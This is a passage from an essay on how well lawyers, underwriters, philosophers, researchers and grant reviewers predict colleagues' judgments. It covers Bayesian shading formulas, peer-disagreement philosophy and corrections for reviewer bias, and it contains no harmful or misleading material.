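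Suppose a driver's liability depends on whether 60 miles an hour was a reasonable speed. Everyone tries to identify the limit that the law implies, and each person's estimate is typically off by about 5 miles an hour. A lawyer who puts the limit at 55 thinks the driver was going too fast. The judge's estimate may differ from hers because of her error, the judge's error or both. If she knows nothing else about the limit, she should estimate about a 76% chance that the judge will also find that the driver was going too fast. A lawyer who puts the limit at 65 should estimate about a 24% chance. Although neither lawyer has reasoned badly, their forecasts are 52 points apart.

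The experiment, with 215 law students and four cases, largely confirmed the model's predictions, including the strong link between a student's own judgment and their forecast. But students who projected too much would show an even stronger link.

*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2019) gives a clearer case of bias. In an exercise at Harvard Law School, Spamann randomly assigned students to represent one side in a mock Supreme Court argument of *United States v. Newman*, an insider-trading case. The students predicted the result after working on the case for 40 minutes or less. More than 50% of those representing the petitioner, the side that had asked the Court to hear the case, predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those representing the other side.

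Unlike a person's own opinion, a randomly assigned role is no evidence of how anyone else will judge. The students' roles therefore did not justify any gap between the two sides' forecasts, yet the gap was more than 30 points. Presumably, the students had spent their time looking for arguments for their own side, and those arguments came to mind when they made their forecasts. The bias did not shrink when they were reminded that prediction requires a more neutral perspective than advocacy.

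The two studies are compatible. A lawyer can reasonably start from her own judgment of a case if she formed it before she had a side to defend. The same caution applies to a grant panel that asks one member to present each application to the others. If Nora has spent an hour preparing to speak for an application, her opinion of it comes partly from the assignment, so it is a less reliable guide to what Tomas will think.

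### Underwriters and the agreement that executives expect

*Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an audit of an insurance company's underwriters, who set the price of policies, and claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), two of the three ran the audit by having several employees judge identical cases. The median difference was 55% between underwriters' prices and 43% between adjusters' payouts. When the three asked 828 senior executives in a variety of industries how much expert judgments would vary, the median answer was 10%.

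If two quotes average $10,000, a 10% difference means that one underwriter asks for $9,500 and the other for $10,500. With a 55% difference, they ask for $7,250 and $12,750. Since 55% was the median difference, an underwriter who predicted that a colleague would quote the same price as she did would be off by at least that much about half the time.

The executives clearly overestimated how much experts agree, but this is different from projection. They were estimating how closely other people agree with one another, and they had no assessments of their own to project because they had not priced any policies. They came from many industries, so their answers are not a forecast by the insurer's managers about its own underwriters. A similar habit may cause both mistakes, since someone who finds her own judgments obvious may assume that any competent person would reach them, but the audit didn't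 test this.

Such wide disagreement may also go unnoticed for a simpler reason. If a company normally gives each policy to one underwriter, nobody sees the price that a second one would have set. Nora learns Tomas's score when the panel meets, but an underwriter may work beside a colleague for years without finding out how much their prices differ.

The book divides the variation into three kinds, which differ in how well a colleague could learn to predict them. Some underwriters consistently charge more than others, and a colleague who saw enough of their prices would notice. Underwriters also react differently to particular cases. One may be unusually wary of restaurants, for example, which a colleague would need to know them well to anticipate. The same underwriter may also judge the same case differently on another day, and a colleague couldn't predict that however well they knew the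 underwriter. The 55% figure combines all three kinds, so it doesn't show how much a well-informed colleague could have predicted.

### Philosophers predicting philosophers

Scholars hear what their colleagues think at conferences and in print. In 2009 the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers asked faculty members at 99 leading philosophy departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, for their views on 30 questions, and received 931 responses. A second questionnaire, the metasurvey, asked people to predict the answers, and 216 of the same faculty group completed it. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) compares the predictions with the survey results, leaving out undecided and other noncommittal answers.

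| Position | Average prediction | Actual support |
|---|---|---|
| Divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five | 71% | 90% |
| Scientific realism: well-supported theories describe the world as it is | 67% | 87% |
| Some statements are true purely because of their meaning | 50% | 71% |
| God does not exist | 76% | 83% |
| The mind is physical | 72% | 68% |
| A person survives teletransportation into a body made of new matter | 55% | 54% |
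| Aesthetic value is subjective | 68% | 46% |

Individual predictions were off by 15 points on average, the same error as mistaking a 65–35 split for an even one. Professional philosophers outside the 99 departments predicted the same group's answers almost as well, with an average error of 17 points.

These errors are large for philosophers predicting their own profession. On the 21 questions with two main answers, the average error was 16.5 points, while guessing an even split every time would have given an average error of 17.4. When the predictions on those questions were averaged together, the error fell to 10 points. Much of the individual error therefore canceled out, and the rest was shared across the profession.

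The philosophers' shared mistake was usually to underestimate the majority. On 16 of the 30 questions, they correctly predicted the leading view but put its support 4 to 21 points too low. On three more, they predicted a fairly close result when one side had a large majority. They predicted the wrong leading view on four, including whether aesthetic value is subjective.

Bourget and Chalmers tested whether respondents overestimate support for their own views. On average, respondents underestimated it by 2.5 points and overestimated support for opposing views by 1.4 points. This seems to contradict all the findings on students and judges.

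Average agreement error can be negative even when there is a false consensus effect. Suppose 70% of philosophers hold a view reputed to be controversial. Those who hold it estimate its support at 59%, and those who reject it estimate 53%, so there is a false consensus effect of 6 points. The holders underestimate agreement with their own position by 11 points, and the others overestimate agreement with theirs by 17. Because the holders outnumber the others, the average error is −2.6 points, almost exactly what Bourget and Chalmers found. When people think opinion is more evenly split than it is, they underestimate support for majority views. Most people hold the majority view on most questions, which pulls the average error down.

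Based on the published figures, respondents would have underestimated support for their own views by about 4.3 points if they had all given the profession's average prediction on each question. They underestimated it by only 2.5, so their predictions must have leaned somewhat toward their own opinions. The difference implies that respondents who held a view predicted roughly 4 points more support for it than those who didn't. This estimate assumes that the 216 respondents held each view in about the same proportion as the 931.

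One would expect a 4-point gap from a philosopher who knew the opinions of about two dozen colleagues and counted her own as one more. That seems a modest number for a working philosopher to know, so the gap is no sign of excessive projection. It is also far smaller than the judges' gap, perhaps because philosophers often hear one another's opinions on free will, while a judge may never have heard a colleague discuss whether silicosis comes from pollution.

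Another result suggests some projection. Philosophers who accepted that people can know some things independently of experience, or who would divert the trolley, made more accurate predictions across the whole metasurvey. These were among the views whose support the profession underestimated most. Someone who holds such a view and shifts their estimate toward it will predict its support more accurately than someone who rejects it, even without knowing more about the profession. Younger philosophers were also more accurate, and accuracy correlated more strongly with year of birth (0.29) than with any single view.

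Shared mistakes about colleagues' views can affect what scholars write. Bourget and Chalmers describe a philosopher who thinks that using the distinction between statements true by meaning and other truths would strengthen her article. She leaves the distinction out because she believes that most of her colleagues reject it. Most of them accept it, so her mistake has made the article weaker by her own standards. If she had assumed that most of her readers shared her view, she would have been right.

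### Researchers who misjudged their own field

The philosophers' survey inspired one in natural language processing, the field that builds computer systems to handle human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) analyzed the answers of 327 researchers who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. They said whether they agreed with a series of statements and predicted what percentage of the field would agree, choosing one of five brackets from 0–20% to 80–100%.

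Some of their predictions were very accurate. They expected 49% of researchers to think that a system trained only on text could in some sense understand language, and 51% did. They were furthest off on whether larger versions of existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, they predicted that 47% believed this, but only 17% did. They also underestimated how many wanted more use of ideas from neighboring sciences (53% predicted, 82% actual) and how many thought the field paid too much attention to benchmark scores (65% predicted, 88% actual).

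Projection can't be the main cause of these errors. Only 17% of those who took a side supported the claim about larger systems, so a researcher who rejected it and assumed that most colleagues agreed with her would have been right. Michael and colleagues counted each bracket as its midpoint, which made 90% the highest possible prediction. Even if every supporter had chosen the top bracket, opponents would have had to predict about 38% support, on average, to bring the overall average to 47%. They therefore underestimated their own side by about 21 points or more.

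Researchers learn what their colleagues think from whoever speaks most. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of large systems did not reflect researchers' opinions. A researcher who keeps hearing a bold claim may conclude that it is widely believed, while many colleagues doubt it but say nothing. This could also explain why researchers underestimated their colleagues' enthusiasm for neighboring sciences, if the enthusiasts rarely draw on those sciences in their own work. Michael and colleagues suggest that few people may know how to get useful results from interdisciplinary work, so researchers publish little of it.

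The actual percentages depend on who responded. The 327 who answered were about 5% of the eligible researchers, and 73% of the respondents worked in universities, where researchers were more critical of industry. For example, 82% of academics thought private firms had too much influence, compared with 58% of researchers in industry. On neighboring sciences, though, support was 68% even among industry researchers, well above the 53% respondents predicted for the field.

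Researchers who were more confident in their predictions were no more accurate. The 5% who called themselves "completely confident" had the largest average error, 20.9 points, and the "slightly confident" had the smallest, 18.5. Some of this error comes from the answer brackets, because someone who chose the correct bracket could still be up to 10 points from the true figure. But this rounding affects everyone alike, so it can't explain why the more confident researchers weren't more accurate. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy among the judges, most of whom were confident about a question on which they disagreed.

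### Reviewers forecasting their co-reviewers

Nora's task is more like a judge's than a philosopher's, because she has to predict opinions about an application that nobody has discussed in public. No one seems to have published a direct test of how well reviewers predict one another's scores. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review (2021)* does propose collecting such forecasts, through a prediction game that reviewers of scientific papers would play after they have all submitted their reviews.

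In its example, Alice, Bob and Charlie score the same paper from one to five on clarity, completeness, correctness, the value of the contribution and overall quality. Alice then predicts Bob's scores after seeing Charlie's, Bob predicts Charlie's after seeing Alice's, and Charlie predicts Alice's after seeing Bob's. Since the scores are already in, reviewers can't change their own after seeing someone else's.

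A funder that tried this would learn whether reviewers give their own scores too much weight, as well as how often they guess correctly. Suppose Alice gives one paper a 5 and Charlie gives it a 3, while on another paper Alice gives the 3 and Charlie the 5. Unless she has some reason to think her scores are more typical than his, she has the same evidence about Bob in both cases and should make the same forecast. If she predicts 4.5 for the first paper and 3.5 for the second, she is giving her own score three times as much weight as Charlie's. Comparing such forecasts over many papers would measure excess projection much as Engelmann and Strobel did in Bonn, but with experienced reviewers and real decisions.

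We can only guess at the result. The Norwegian funders' reviews, where the reliability of a single review was below 0.3, suggest that a reviewer who expects colleagues to repeat her score will often be wrong. The contract studies suggest that she will be most mistaken when her own score is unusual, but no less confident.

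## When one's own assessment is the best forecast of a peer's

A reviewer's own score can be the best evidence she has about a colleague's, even though the two often differ. How far her prediction should depart from her own score depends mainly on how strongly their scores correlate and on whether either knows something the other doesn't.

### Shading toward the average

Suppose Nora and Tomas review for a scheme in which scores average 5, and Nora gives an application a 7. If *m* is the average score and *r* is the inter-rater reliability, her best forecast of Tomas's score is

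*m* + *r* × (her score − *m*).

With a reliability of 0.5, she should forecast 6. This adjustment, called shading, moves her forecast from her own score toward the average.

The formula gives the amount of regression toward the average. Suppose the applications' quality and the reviewers' personal errors each have a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the average). Scores then have a variance of 2, half of which comes from quality, so the reliability is 0.5. When Nora gives applications a 7, two points above average, only one of those points, on average, reflects their quality, so Tomas's scores for them will average 6.

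Tomas's score could still differ a good deal from 6. Nora remains unsure of the application's quality (a variance of 0.5), and Tomas will add an error of his own (a variance of 1). The total variance is 1.5, so her forecast will typically miss by about 1.2 points. If she had forecast 5 without opening the application, she would typically have missed by about 1.4 points, so reading it carefully improved her forecast by only about a fifth of a point.

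The table compares shading with two simpler policies over many applications, again with a variance of 2. The typical miss is the square root of the average squared error.

| Reliability | Miss if she repeats her own score | Miss if she always forecasts the average | Miss if she shades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.22 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.63 | 1.41 | 0.62 |

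An evaluator's own score predicts a peer's score better than the average does only when the reliability is above 0.5. At 0.9, repeating her own score is almost as accurate as adjusting it toward the average. At 0.25, the average is a better forecast than her own score, and moving a quarter of the way from the average toward her score is better still.

The rule assumes that the two reviewers are equally strict and spread their scores equally widely. If one is known to be stricter, the forecast needs a further correction.

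### Finding the right reliability

Grant reviewers are usually near the top row of the table, but published figures can make them look more consistent than they are, because many are for the average of several reviews. According to *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, the reliability of average ratings at the Austrian Science Fund was between 0.38 and 0.55, depending on the research area. The data set had 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals, or about 2.8 ratings each (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012, *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*).

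If the average of *k* reviews has reliability *R*, a single review has reliability *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*). The Austrian figures give roughly 0.18 to 0.30, almost the same as the 0.18 to 0.29 that Hesselberg and colleagues found for single reviews in Norway. If Nora used 0.55 when the right figure was 0.30, she would forecast 6.1 for Tomas instead of 5.6.

Reliability also depends on which applications the reviewers are scoring. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* describes seven earlier studies that found reliability between 0.00 and 0.50. Several of them covered only a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18%. Researchers who analyzed the full range found reliability of around 0.6.

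Suppose Nora and Tomas score only a shortlist. With the weak applications gone, quality varies less, say with a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, while the variance of the reviewers' personal errors is still 1. The reliability therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.2 (0.25 out of 1.25). If shortlisted applications average 7 and Nora gives one a 9, she should forecast that Tomas will give it 7.4, even though she judged the application as carefully as before.

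Mutz and colleagues add that reliability can vary with the discipline and the size of the grant. Nora should therefore take both the average and the reliability from past applications of the same kind.

### Errors that reviewers share

So far, Nora's errors have been unrelated to Tomas's. In practice, a polished summary might make a weak design look strong to both of them, or they might have learned the same mistaken rule of thumb from a textbook.

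Suppose half of the variance in each reviewer's error comes from mistakes that both make. Each reviewer's scores still have a variance of 2, half of it from quality.

| | Separate errors | Half of the error shared |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater reliability | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Forecast of Tomas's score after Nora gives a 7 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Best estimate of quality after Nora gives a 7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Best estimate of quality if Tomas also gives a 7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |

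If two grant reviewers, Nora and Tomas, start to make more of the same errors, Nora should give her own score more weight when she forecasts Tomas's, even though neither has become better at judging applications. She also learns less about an application from his agreement, since he may have made the same mistake. A funder that rewarded reviewers for accurately forecasting one another's scores would therefore reward shared errors as much as shared insight.

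### When no shading is needed

Suppose Nora thinks a project has a 60% chance of finishing on time. Tomas started with the same prior and has read the same application, but he has also read a report by someone who visited the laboratory. Nora hasn't seen the report. What probability should she expect him to give?

Suppose there are 100 projects that look just like this one to Nora, and she expects 60 of them to finish on time. The visitor writes encouraging reports on 48 of those 60 and on 12 of the other 40, and discouraging reports on the rest. Of the 60 projects with encouraging reports, 48 will finish on time, so Tomas will say 80%. Of the 40 with discouraging reports, 12 will finish on time, so he will say 30%. On average he will say 60% (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30), which is the same as Nora's estimate.

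Tomas's estimate will on average equal Nora's, however accurate the report is. If she expected the report to raise his estimate on average, she would already have a reason to raise her own. In general, if a peer shares her prior and knows at least everything she knows, her best forecast of the peer's estimate is her own. This follows from the law of iterated expectations, which concerns averages. In this example, Tomas will never say 60%. Nora's forecast will be off by either 20 or 30 points, but she can't tell in advance in which direction.

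In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Elga (2006) describes the same relationship in reverse, with another person's assessment determining one's own. He completely defers to his local weather forecaster, so if he learned that she put the chance of rain at 60%, he would too. She has all his information and more, and he trusts what she does with it. But he would stop deferring if he had been secretly seeding the clouds, because he would expect her to give a low probability, such as 5%, while his own would be much higher. Similarly, if Nora knows something that Tomas doesn't, she has to forecast what he will think without it.

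Ordinary peers are in this position more often than it might seem, because each has a reaction to the application that the other can't see. Nora's immediate reaction was a 7, and after allowing for her own error, she estimated the application's quality at 6. If Tomas also reports a best estimate instead of his immediate reaction, she should expect his reaction to average 6 and his estimate, which he will shade toward 5, to average 5.5. If he reads her review first, he can use both reactions, and she should expect his estimate to average 6, the same as hers. So Nora has the least need to shade her estimate further when she forecasts someone who will read her review before deciding, such as a senior colleague.

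### Disagreement that nobody can predict

Aumann (1976) proved a related result in *Agreeing to Disagree*. If two people have the same prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Suppose Nora says 60% and Tomas says 70%. Each learns that the other's evidence points to a different figure, which is a reason to revise. They can't both keep their figures once these are common knowledge unless they started from different priors.

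Aumann's result describes opinions that have stopped changing. *Disagreement is unpredictable* (Hanson, 2002) proves a result that applies while people are still talking and receiving new information. If two people have the same prior, neither can ever announce to the other which way the other will disagree.

The proof compares Nora's estimate, Tomas's estimate, and Nora's forecast of Tomas's estimate. Averaged over all the situations the two might be in, given what is common knowledge between them, all three must equal the true average of the quantity being estimated. The gaps between Nora's forecasts and her own estimates therefore average zero. If it were common knowledge that her forecast is never below her own estimate, no gap could be negative, so every gap would have to be zero.

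Nora can still privately expect Tomas's estimate to be lower than hers, as she did when she estimated 6 and expected him to estimate 5.5. But if she tells him so, he will realize that her reaction was above average and raise his estimate. If her reaction was only just above average, his new estimate will probably be higher than hers. So she can't truthfully promise that his estimate will still be lower after she tells him.

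Real colleagues do predict the direction of their disagreements. Everyone on a panel, including Tomas, may know that he will be the harshest, and he will still be the harshest. In such cases the panel members have different priors, or their scores aren't pure estimates of the same fact. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Hanson and Cowen (2007) think that most disagreement comes from random influences on people's beliefs, combined with each person's prior belief that he reasons better than others.

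Limited brainpower doesn't fully explain it either. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considers people who want to reason perfectly but can't do all the computation. If they meet some simple consistency standards, they can knowingly disagree about a subject only if they also disagree about how large someone's average error is. On this account, if Nora and Tomas still disagreed after a full discussion, they would really be disagreeing about who makes more mistakes, and more facts about the application wouldn't settle it.

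### Yes-or-no questions

Nora may have to forecast a verdict instead of a number. Suppose she has to decide whether an application meets the scheme's eligibility rules, which is a question with a right answer. Let *c* be her confidence that she has it right, and *q* the share of such questions that Tomas gets right. They will agree if both are right or both are wrong. If his mistakes are unrelated to hers, the chance of that is

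*cq* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*).

At 80% each, this gives the 68% from the example near the start. Nora's best guess is that Tomas will give the same answer as she does, but he will disagree about a third of the time.

| Nora's confidence | Tomas is right 60% of the time | Tomas is right 80% of the time | Tomas is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 56% | 58% |
| 80% | 56% | 68% | 74% |
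| 90% | 58% | 74% | 82% |

As long as both figures are above 50%, the chance of agreement is too, so shading lowers her confidence in the prediction but never changes which answer she should predict. The chance of agreement is also lower than either figure, so she should always be less sure that Tomas will agree with her than that she is right. On a hard question, where both figures might be 60%, her prediction is barely better than a coin toss.

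Shared mistakes also affect how often two reviewers agree. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021), a paper on using agreement between machine-learning models to estimate their accuracy, includes a formula that accounts for them. Applied to two reviewers, the chance of agreement is 1, minus both error rates, plus twice the share of cases in which both are wrong. Suppose each reviewer is wrong on 20% of cases. They agree 60% of the time if they are never wrong together, 68% if their mistakes are unrelated, and 100% if they always make the same mistakes.

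Once Nora learns Tomas's answer, she should revise her confidence. If both were 80% reliable and their mistakes were unrelated, his agreement should raise her confidence to 94% (0.64 out of 0.68), and his disagreement should lower it to 50%. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, those figures average 80%, where she started. Before she hears his answer, she knows it will change her confidence but not in which direction.

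### Whether the evidence allows only one verdict

Those calculations treat every disagreement on a yes-or-no question as somebody's mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether two people can study the same evidence, make no mistake and still reach different conclusions. According to the uniqueness thesis, for any body of evidence, only one level of confidence in a given claim is rational. Permissivists think more than one can be. If the uniqueness thesis is true and Nora has judged well, any peer who judges the same evidence well will agree with her. If permissivists are right, she also has to know how Tomas weighs evidence to predict his conclusion.

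In 2005, the philosopher Roger White defended uniqueness by arguing that if the evidence permitted either of two conclusions, someone who wanted the truth would gain nothing by weighing it. She could just as well take a pill that made her believe one of the two at random. Titelbaum and Kopec reply in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently* that White confuses the existence of two permissible answers with an even chance between them. If a bin holds at least one red jellybean and at least one green one, a jellybean picked at random is not necessarily equally likely to be either color.

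Titelbaum and Kopec illustrate the reply with ten people in a room who have the same evidence but different methods of reasoning. On every question, nine reach the true conclusion and one reaches the opposite. Which person is wrong varies unpredictably, so each is right 90% of the time. Titelbaum and Kopec think everyone in the room may rationally trust their own method, even though they all know that somebody disagrees. White could object that nine of the methods, or all ten, fall short of the single correct one. But the example still answers the charge that a permissivist might as well take the pill, since each person's method is far more reliable than a coin toss.

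The strongest case against accepting two answers as equally well supported comes from Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*. A doctor prefers the simpler of two explanations for a patient's symptoms and gives it 65%. Her colleague prefers the one that fits the data slightly better and gives the simpler one 35%. The explanations call for different treatments, and the treatment she favors is excruciating. Christensen thinks she can't prescribe it while admitting that her colleague's opinion is just as well supported, so she has to either conclude that he has weighed the evidence badly or move toward his view.

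In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly is less convinced that there is always one right answer. If 70% confidence in a claim is reasonable, he sees no reason why slightly less should be unreasonable. He finds the uniqueness thesis most plausible when people must simply believe a claim or not, and less plausible the more finely they can grade their confidence. *An Argument For Uniqueness About Evidential Support* (2016) reports Kelly's reply that White's arguments show at most that a single person can't rationally take either of two views, which leaves room for two people to differ.

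A score out of ten is finely graded, and it usually combines several criteria. Suppose Nora and Tomas agree that an application deserves a 9 for novelty and a 5 for feasibility. If Nora gives novelty 70% of the weight and Tomas gives it 30%, her score is 7.8 and his is 6.2. Tomas's score depends on the weighting he uses, even if defenders of uniqueness are right that only one weighting is correct. Nora can therefore forecast his score without settling that question, but she needs to find out whether he weighs the criteria as she does. His past scores can show her that.

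The dispute over permissivism doesn't matter when logic settles the answer. Titelbaum and Kopec accept that any plausible form of permissivism must require rational people to get deductive questions right. So Nora's own answer is a better guide to whether Tomas will find that a budget adds up than to whether he will find it justified.

### What a peer's disagreement shows

Suppose Nora learns that Tomas's verdict is the opposite of hers. If she then has to predict the verdict of a third reviewer, Ingrid, her forecast will depend on how much weight she gives his verdict and her own.

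Elga argues that someone who disagrees with a peer should give the two verdicts equal weight. He imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the official results. At the start they count each other as peers, which for Elga means that each thinks they are equally likely to be mistaken if they disagree. Suppose one of them took herself to be 70% likely to be right in every disagreement. After 100 disagreements she would think she had been right in about 70 and conclude that she was the better judge, though she had learned only that they disagreed. Elga finds that absurd and concludes that she should have stayed at 50%.

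Christensen reaches a similar view using the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out everyone's share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. He thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely. The friend who got $43 has a calculation that supports her answer, but so does the other friend. Under Christensen's rule, she must judge who made the mistake on grounds independent of the reasoning in dispute.

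One sometimes has grounds for trusting one's own answer over a peer's. If a friend splitting a bill with Christensen said that each share was $450, more than the whole bill, Christensen would barely revise his own answer. Checking that a share is smaller than the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend has evidently not done it. Elga's equal weight view also takes into account the circumstances of each disagreement. If Nora knew beforehand that Tomas would be the mistaken one in 80% of their disagreements on hot days, she should be 80% confident that she is right when they disagree on a hot day.

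Kelly rejects equal weight as a general rule, though he accepts that two people with equally reliable thermometers shouldn't favor their own reading. He defends the Total Evidence View, in which the right response depends on everything the person knows, including the original evidence and both opinions. In earlier work he held that how far each person should move depends on whose first opinion fitted the evidence better.

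Nora has more reason to weight the two scores equally when she forecasts Ingrid's score than when she judges the application itself. Even if Nora read the evidence correctly and Tomas didn't, Ingrid may make the same mistake as Tomas. As in the prediction game with Alice, Bob and Charlie, the two scores deserve equal weight unless Nora knows that one of them is more typical. Suppose Nora gives a 7 and Tomas gives a 5, the average score is 5 and the reliability is 0.5. Each score should get a weight of *r*/(1 + *r*), or one third, so Nora's forecast for Ingrid falls from 6 to about 5.7.

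The ten people in Titelbaum and Kopec's room show why a single dissenter can matter so much. Before comparing notes, each person has an 80% chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen colleague (a 90% chance that she is right, times the eight in nine colleagues who would then agree with her). If the colleague disagrees, she should lower her confidence in her own answer from 90% to 50%, because one of the two must be the odd one out. Her forecast for the next colleague also falls to 50%, because the other eight all agree with one another. Knowing that somebody might disagree gave her no reason to lower her confidence, but meeting a dissenter at random did, because she had an 80% chance of meeting someone who agreed.

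Disagreement is often unsurprising when scores are noisy. If scores have a variance of 2 and a reliability of 0.5, two reviewers typically differ by about 1.4 points, so a two-point gap is ordinary. *Peer Review of Grant Applications* (Giraudeau, Leyrat and colleagues, 2011) uses reliability to identify proposals whose reviews differ enough for a committee to discuss them. Nora can use the same reasoning to decide whether Tomas's score needs an explanation or reflects only the usual noise.

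### Checking the conditions

Nora's own assessment, adjusted toward the average when scores are noisy, is her best forecast of Tomas's under five conditions. She or the funder can test each one.

- They have the same material. Nora can check which files Tomas received. If he has something she lacks, her forecast will be less accurate, but she has no reason to move it in either direction. If she has something he lacks, such as a revised budget, she should forecast his reaction to the old one.
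- They apply the same criteria. The funder can ask both of them to score a few borderline applications and explain the scores. Training helps to bring reviewers into line. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, showed a short training video to professors of public health before they scored summaries of proposals. Compared with professors who didn't see it, they spent longer reading the criteria and agreed more in their scores, whether or not they had reviewed before.
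- They have similar training and experience. The funder can compare the reliability of pairs of reviewers from the same field with that of pairs from different fields. This condition may matter less than one would expect. Hesselberg and colleagues tested whether reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise were related to how much they agreed, and most of the effects they found were small. Reviewers of the same gender disagreed less. Funders may also choose reviewers for their differences, since, as the study's *Registered report protocol* points out, some disagreement is desirable when peers bring different expertise.
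- Neither of them leans in a known direction. Nora can average the gap between her scores and Tomas's over the applications they have both reviewed. With 25 applications and the figures used above, chance alone would typically produce an average gap of about 0.3 points. An average gap of a full point is therefore strong evidence that one of them is stricter, while a gap of 0.2 is no evidence of anything.
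- Nora has no better sample of opinion. If she has seen three other reviewers' scores for the same application, her own is only one of four. With a reliability of 0.5, each should get a weight of 0.2. If she gave a 7 and the others gave 5, 5 and 4, she should forecast 5.2 for Tomas, well below the 6 she would have forecast from her own score alone.

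## Correcting the forecast for a peer's background and biases

Few pairs of reviewers meet all five conditions. Nora may know that Tomas scores harshly, or that he trained among people who distrust her favorite method. She can still start from her own assessment if she corrects it for the differences she knows about.

Solan and colleagues quote the linguist Noam Chomsky, who suggests that listeners may do something similar. When Peter listens to Mary, he may assume that she is "identical to him, modulo M", meaning identical apart from a set of modifications, M, that he has to work out. Chomsky adds that this is sometimes easy, sometimes hard and sometimes hopeless.

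A forecaster can adjust only for differences they notice. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an 1864 English case, a buyer had agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship named *Peerless*. Two ships of that name sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The price of cotton fell between their arrivals, and the buyer refused the cotton that came on the later ship. The court accepted his argument that there was no contract because he and the seller had meant different ships. Neither man could have allowed for the other's meaning without knowing that there were two ships.

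To forecast Tomas's score, Nora should start from her own, move it toward the average and adjust it for what she knows about him. She should then widen the range of scores she considers likely, because her knowledge of him is uncertain too.

### Adding biases to the formula

The basic shading formula treats Nora and Tomas as equally strict. Let *b*₁ be Nora's bias, meaning how far above the average reviewer she usually scores, and let *b*₂ be Tomas's. A harsh reviewer has a negative bias. Her best forecast of his score is then

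*m* + *b*₂ + *r* × (her score − *m* − *b*₁).

Suppose the average score is 5, the reliability is 0.5, and Nora gives an application a 7. She usually scores half a point above the average reviewer, and Tomas scores half a point below. Subtracting her leniency gives 6.5, which is 1.5 points above average. Shading halves that difference to 0.75, so a typical reviewer should give the application about 5.75. Subtracting half a point for Tomas's severity gives a forecast of 5.25. If she had shaded her score without correcting for leniency or severity, she would have forecast 6.

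A point of severity in Tomas lowers the forecast by a full point, but a point of leniency in Nora lowers it by only half a point, because shading has already discounted her score. The forecast therefore depends on how Nora explains the one-point gap. She would forecast 5.0 if she attributed the whole gap to Tomas's severity, and 5.5 if she attributed it all to her own leniency.

Reviewers can also differ in how widely they spread their scores. If Tomas's scores vary half as much as Nora's, she should halve the last part of the formula as well, which gives a forecast of about 4.9.

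Many biases affect only some cases. If Tomas takes 1.5 points off any otherwise typical project that relies on interviews, *b*₂ is −1.5 for those projects and zero for the rest. Nora shouldn't assume he is harsh in general when she forecasts his score for a project that relies on laboratory work.

If Nora knows how Tomas weights the criteria, she can do better than adding a fixed amount, by applying his weights to her own marks. The earlier application deserved a 9 for novelty and a 5 for feasibility. Nora gave novelty 70% of the weight and Tomas gave it 30%, so using his weights turns her 7.8 into 6.2. If scores average 5 on both criteria and the reliability is 0.5, her forecast falls from 6.4 to 5.6. She shouldn't then also subtract something for his known coolness toward novel projects, since that would count the same difference twice.

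### Finding the biases in past scores

When Nora compares her scores with Tomas's on applications they have both reviewed, she learns the gap between them but not how much each of them contributes to it. If she averages a point above him, she may be lenient, he may be harsh, or each may be half a point from the average reviewer. She needs other reviewers' scores to tell which.

Nora's leniency is better judged by comparing her past scores with those that other people gave the same applications. Comparing them with the scheme's average is simplest, but it can mislead. If her scores average 6 and the scheme's average is 5, she looks one point lenient, but she may have received stronger applications than most reviewers.

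A short record makes most biases look larger than they are. A reviewer whose first few scores are low may be harsh, or may have drawn weak applications or had a few bad days. Since very harsh reviewers are rarer than ordinary ones, Nora should count only part of the observed gap as bias. This is regression toward the average again, applied to reviewers instead of applications.

The share to count is *n* / (*n* + *s*²/*v*), where *n* is the number of past scores, *s*² is the variance of one reviewer's scores and *v* is the variance of biases among reviewers. The table uses a score variance of 2, as before, and assumes that funders assigned applications at random and that Nora compares each reviewer with a well-established average.

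| Past scores | Share to count if biases are typically 0.5 points | Share to count if biases are typically 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 8 | 50% | 14% |
| 24 | 75% | 32% |
| 72 | 90% | 59% |

Suppose biases are typically half a point, and Nora has eight past scores from each of them. Hers average 6 and his average 4. Nora should count half of each average's distance from 5, which gives the example's biases of +0.5 and −0.5. If she compared Tomas's scores with those that many other reviewers gave the same applications, four scores would be enough to count half the gap, because differences in the applications' quality would no longer add noise.

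The last column is probably closer to the Norwegian funders' experience. With the error variance used here, biases of 0.2 points would account for only about 2% of the typical disagreement between two reviewers, and Hesselberg and colleagues found that adjusting for leniency removed about 1.5%. In schemes like those, a reviewer who gave eight low scores probably just disliked those eight applications.

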